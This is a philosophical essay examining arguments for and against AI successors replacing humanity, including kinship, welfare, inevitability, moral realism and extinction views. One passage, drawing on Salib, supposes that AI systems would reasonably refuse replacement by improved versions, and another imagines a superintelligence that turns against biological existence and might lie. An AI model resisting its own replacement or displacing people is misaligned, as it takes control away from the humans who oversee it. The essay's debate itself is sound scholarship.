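The argument from descent appeals to kinship, while the charge of speciesism assumes that it's wrong to favour our own kind. If kinship is a good reason to favour someone, a woman can reasonably want to leave the world to her human grandchildren, who are related to her by blood as well as culture. If it isn't, we have no reason to favour AI systems for being our descendants.

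Replacing humanity isn't justified whether or not kinship counts morally. A successionist could reply to opponents that if kinship counts, AI systems are kin too, and if it doesn't, humans have no special standing. But parents don't disinherit one child because they have had another, so even if AI systems were our kin, that would be no reason to displace human children. And if kinship doesn't count, we should give everyone's interests equal consideration, which protects people who are already alive.

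Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest a better way to combine the two ideas. They reject discrimination by species, but think we would have extra duties to AI systems because we made them. We could accept these duties without claiming that the systems were family. But parents have similar duties to human children, so these duties are a reason to provide for both AI systems and children.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson uses the word "descendant" literally for anything that we cause to resemble us and that tends to produce more things like itself. So a novel is its author's descendant, and a pebble that moves because you kicked another pebble into it just about counts as one too. He thinks the descendants who most deserve our indulgence are those that inherit more of our features, need our support more, do less harm to our other descendants and are more likely to spread widely. An AI that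 replaced humanity would do badly on two of these criteria, because it would hardly need our support and would harm our human descendants.

The worthiness test conflicts with the argument from descent in another way. Applying the test means judging successors by values people hold now or could come to hold, whereas Hanson wants us to accept values we might dislike. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, some successionists think it is wrong even to align AI systems with human values, because the systems could become our moral superiors. But if we refuse to influence their values, we can't be confident they will be worthy. Patel suggested bringing them up as good parents bring up children, which would also mean shaping their values.

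Descent doesn't matter in the welfare argument. Suppose astronomers discovered machines, built by another species on a distant planet, that could live better than any we could make. If we could send them our resources, the welfare argument would favour doing so. On the argument from descent, we would have no more reason to do this than to leave our house to a happy stranger. Faggella might also reject these machines if they were blissful but never developed.

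Arguments with different assumptions can support the same conclusion, but they can't be combined if accepting one means rejecting another. If one witness saw the butler commit the murder in the kitchen at noon, and another saw him do it in the garden at midnight, a jury should not be twice as confident that he is guilty. The welfare argument and the charge of speciesism fit together best, because both ask us to be impartial. But someone who relies on those two has to give up the comforting thought that the AIs replacing us are our own children, because it appeals to our partiality.

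### If every successor must yield to a better one

Suppose designers could build creatures whose lives were twice as good as ours. If that is a reason for us to make way for them, they would have the same reason to make way once somebody could design creatures with lives twice as good as theirs, and no group would ever keep its place permanently.

Whether this is absurd depends on the pace. If a better model appeared every day, and each had to vanish at once to free resources for the next, none would live long enough to have the good life that was meant to justify replacement. But Shiller recommends replacement only when the gain is significant and those who make way lose comparatively little. Under that rule, the members of each kind could live out their lives and leave the world to a better kind. This is demanding, but parents who hope their children will do better than they did, and their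 grandchildren better still, wouldn't find it absurd.

The same rule can give us a reason to wait. Suppose each new design improves lives by 10%, and a gain is significant only if it reaches 50%. One improvement is too small, but five together make lives 61% better, so we should skip the first four designs and let the fifth replace us. If a better design were always coming, we might wait forever. Shiller could reply that each delay means one fewer generation of better lives, so at some point another improvement isn't worth waiting for.

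The successors might not want to be replaced either. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems that could improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, because the improved systems would threaten their originals just as smarter-than-human AI threatens us. Salib wants to estimate how dangerous AI is, but the argument also bears on whether we may refuse to be replaced. If an AI system could reasonably refuse to be replaced by a better one, then our own refusal isn't mere prejudice. And if the first successor did refuse, its builders would have determined the future, perhaps by accident.

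*Why I am not a successionist* suggests that a long chain of successors is acceptable only if every link matters for its own sake. In one example, a family's minds are copied into a computer, where their descendants evolve very quickly before returning to the world. This might be acceptable if every simulated generation had a full life, because we value our children whether or not they give us grandchildren. The post contrasts this gradual evolution with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and kind, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

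The first generation might be appalled by the last even if each generation approved of the next. If each successor kept nine-tenths of what its predecessor valued, only about a third of our values would be left after ten steps. Choosing one measure of worth and trying to increase it wouldn't by itself prevent this. If we chose complexity, for example, and used one standard mathematical definition of it, the highest-scoring successor would be random noise.

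### Whether a successor would last

In 2026 one critic of succession tried to persuade people who have no special loyalty to humanity and only want intelligence to flourish for as long as possible. The critic relied on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. Evolution has been improving living things since life began, the critic argued, while AI is new and most of its progress so far has depended on people, so AI is more likely to stagnate or die out.

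The critic imagines replacing all ants with "Ants 2.0", which are as intelligent as pigeons but have no instinct to dig nests, lay scent trails or look after their young. They would soon die out despite their intelligence. A superintelligent AI might similarly lack a trait it didn't know it needed. For example, it might be so cautious about altering itself that it never improved again, or so eager to do so that its mind gradually deteriorated.

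The ants aren't a very good comparison, because a superintelligence, unlike a pigeon, could study everything biologists know and might work out what it was missing. The Lindy effect is also hard to apply here, because life has lasted about four billion years but our own species only about 300,000, and most species that have ever evolved are extinct.

The critic's stronger argument is that destroying humanity takes much less ability than keeping a civilisation going for millions of years. An AI might manage the first and fail at the second, leaving nobody to start again. One reader replied that a successor could keep people alive to help it if it got stuck. The critic answered that if the AI's own values had caused the problem, people could help only if they had the power to overrule it. So even someone who didn't care about humans in particular would have a reason to leave them some control,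 at least until AI systems had run their own affairs successfully for a very long time.

### From inevitable to acceptable

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. Even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that we should not resist it. Everyone will die eventually, but murder is still wrong, and doctors are right to postpone death.

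If succession is inevitable, we do nothing wrong by failing to prevent it, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. We might also do better to spend our effort on making the successors kind. But people who dread succession could accept both points and still object to being told to welcome it.

Other people treat inevitability as a reason to hurry. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes the technology entrepreneurs Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who say that our only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to begin it. A looter could use much the same argument to justify stealing from a shop that a crowd is going to empty anyway. The choice they describe could also matter a great deal, because a delay of fifty years would let most people now living finish their lives in a human world and give researchers time to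 learn whether machines can feel.

It is also unclear whether succession is inevitable. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball of OpenAI writes that many people in technology quietly expect competition between companies to end humanity's primacy in the economy, though he doesn't consider this a positive vision. As he describes it, competition keeps any single company from holding back, but companies might still be able to do so together.

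Some of the people building AI seem to see the problem this way. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Teslo's remark that some of them want an external force to stop them, because they feel unable to stop on their own. That is a reason for a law or a treaty. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handing over power that he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If that option is still open, a handover isn't inevitable yet.

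### The point of view of the universe

When Sutton asks us to take the universe's point of view, he echoes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that from this point of view one individual's good matters no more than another's. Williams denied that such a point of view exists. But the phrase can mean different things, depending on what one thinks morality is.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, just as the Earth was round before anyone knew it. For them, taking the universe's point of view could mean trying to see those truths without bias. If a world of happy machines were better than ours, people who disagreed would be mistaken. But a realist needn't be a successionist, because it might also be a moral truth that it's wrong to take someone's home and give it to someone happier.

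Anti-realists think there are no moral truths of this kind, and that right and wrong depend in some way on what people care about. For them, the point of view of the universe is an attitude someone can adopt, of caring equally about everyone who can be happy or suffer. If a father cares more about his own daughter, an anti-realist who supports succession can invite him to share this attitude but can't show that he has missed a fact.

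One reader of *Why I am not a successionist* replied that the post seems to assume moral realism when it concedes that defining value in terms of human bodies would be hard to justify. If there are no independent moral facts, someone who has thought about it and doesn't want humanity to be replaced needs no further justification. That seems right, but the same is true of a successionist. The two would still have to share a planet, so they would need fair rules for settling their disagreement.

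*A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) discusses a scenario that Metzinger, a philosopher, calls "benevolent artificial anti-natalism". People build a superintelligence to help them think about ethics. It understands our minds, and perhaps our values, better than we do, and it comes to oppose biological existence, at least in its current form. A moral realist might treat this conclusion the way a patient treats a specialist's diagnosis. An anti-realist would ask whether the machine had worked out what we would think if we reasoned well, or had formed a preference of its own. Either way, we would have to check its reasoning, because a machine that was mistaken or lying could tell us the same thing.

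Forethought published a proposal to hand decisions to morally reflective AI systems, and it raises a similar question. A moral realist can expect better reasoners to find more of the moral truth, but an anti-realist has to decide whose values the reasoning should start from, since two equally clever systems that began with different values might never agree.

### Three views of human extinction

Émile Torres classifies views about human extinction by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process is bad, for example because it involves suffering or early death. On further-loss views, it is also bad that there are no more people afterwards, since happiness, art or science may be lost. Pro-extinctionists think a world without us would be better than one in which we continue, though almost all of them condemn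 killing people to bring about extinction.

Torres applies this classification to a superintelligent AI that causes our extinction, either by force or by giving everyone good philosophical arguments against having children.

| View | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and many think the lost future is the worst part | Still very bad |
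| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but the world afterwards is better than before | Good |

On an equivalence view, whether it would be bad for the AI to kill everyone instantly and painlessly depends on whether death harms the person who dies. Most of us think it does, but the followers of the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus did not. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, emphasises how terrible a violent extinction would be. People who knew that everyone was about to die would suffer in a way that victims of ordinary disasters do not, because they couldn't take comfort in knowing that others would live on.

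Successionists don't fit neatly into one of these groups. Someone who accepts the total view would consider an empty universe an enormous loss. Sidgwick, who held such a view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But if happier machines took our place, someone who accepts the total view could agree with pro-extinctionists that our disappearance was an improvement.

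As Torres points out, two people can agree that we must prevent human extinction while only one of them wants *Homo sapiens* to survive, because they may define "human" differently. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the word to include any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By that definition, AI systems could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction, if the systems counted as our descendants and had that moral status.

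The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch, who sees radical environmentalists and transhumanists converging in a "revolt against humanity". Both groups may be willing to see humanity end, but they want different things to follow. An environmentalist who hopes forests will grow over our cities would be dismayed to see data centres there instead. And pro-extinctionists who think conscious life contains too much suffering have little reason to want conscious machines.

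### Why the ideas spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Kulveit focuses more on why people come to believe in succession than on whether they are right. He argues that AI developers are under psychological strain. Most of them know the arguments that AI could be disastrous, yet they are building it and want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, fear a catastrophe and want to be on the winning side. Believing that the end of humanity is a noble step in history makes these feelings easier to bear.

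He thinks people assemble this comforting story from existing ideas, such as guilt about the environment, the fight against racism, faith in progress and admiration for power. AI systems may help spread it. A chatbot that claims to be conscious can win people's protection and money, although companies have reasons to train their systems to deny being conscious.

Even if Kulveit is right, he hasn't shown that successionists are wrong. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a poor reason to believe anything about benzene, but benzene does have a ring structure. Kulveit believes that successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, but he puts his arguments against them in an appendix.

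How a belief spreads can still affect how much we trust the people who hold it. If developers would find succession comforting whether or not it was a good idea, its popularity among them is weak evidence that it is one. The same caution applies to opposition to succession, since evolution would have made us want our own kind to survive whether or not we deserved to. One reader of Kulveit's essay objected that someone could write a very similar one about the spread of worries over AI safety, and Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who expect doom.

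### The most defensible version

Kulveit accuses successionists of defending a modest claim and then relying on a bolder one. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and could even be desirable. The bolder one is that the succession we are likely to get if we don't prevent it will be good. Someone can defend the modest claim without accepting the bolder one.

In its most defensible form, succession would be voluntary and gradual. People would know from long experience that the successors had good lives, and nobody would lose anything they had a claim to. Suppose enough couples chose artificial children that each human generation was 80% as large as the last. A population of eight billion would take about a hundred generations, or roughly three thousand years, to fall to one or two people. People could change their minds at almost any point before the end.

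This version avoids most of the objections to replacement. It wouldn't cut anyone's life short or let a few companies decide for everyone, and the successors could later make way for others on the same terms. Cohen, Frick and anyone else who thinks our species is valuable in itself could still regret its loss. A believer in the total view might instead object that three thousand years is a long time to spend resources on people when machines could be happier.

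Voluntary succession might also never lead to replacement. If even one community kept having enough children, humanity would survive. A supporter of voluntary succession would have to accept that, because pressuring the community to stop would mean the succession was no longer voluntary.

Fairness doesn't require us to begin even this kind of succession, since machines that haven't been built have no claims. If we have a reason to begin it, it is that the successors' lives would be good.

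But fairness affects how people may try to prevent succession. A couple who wanted to raise an artificial child could ask why the law forbade it when their neighbours were free to have a baby. If the child would be happy and harmless, and the couple could look after it properly, it is hard to see a good answer, so a ban might be unfair to them.

Fairness would matter most towards the end of the succession, when the remaining humans would be expensive to look after. A hospital for two hundred people costs far more per patient than one for a million, and machines would have no use for it. If the machines closed it because its electricity could produce more well-being elsewhere, the last humans would no longer be leaving the world by choice.
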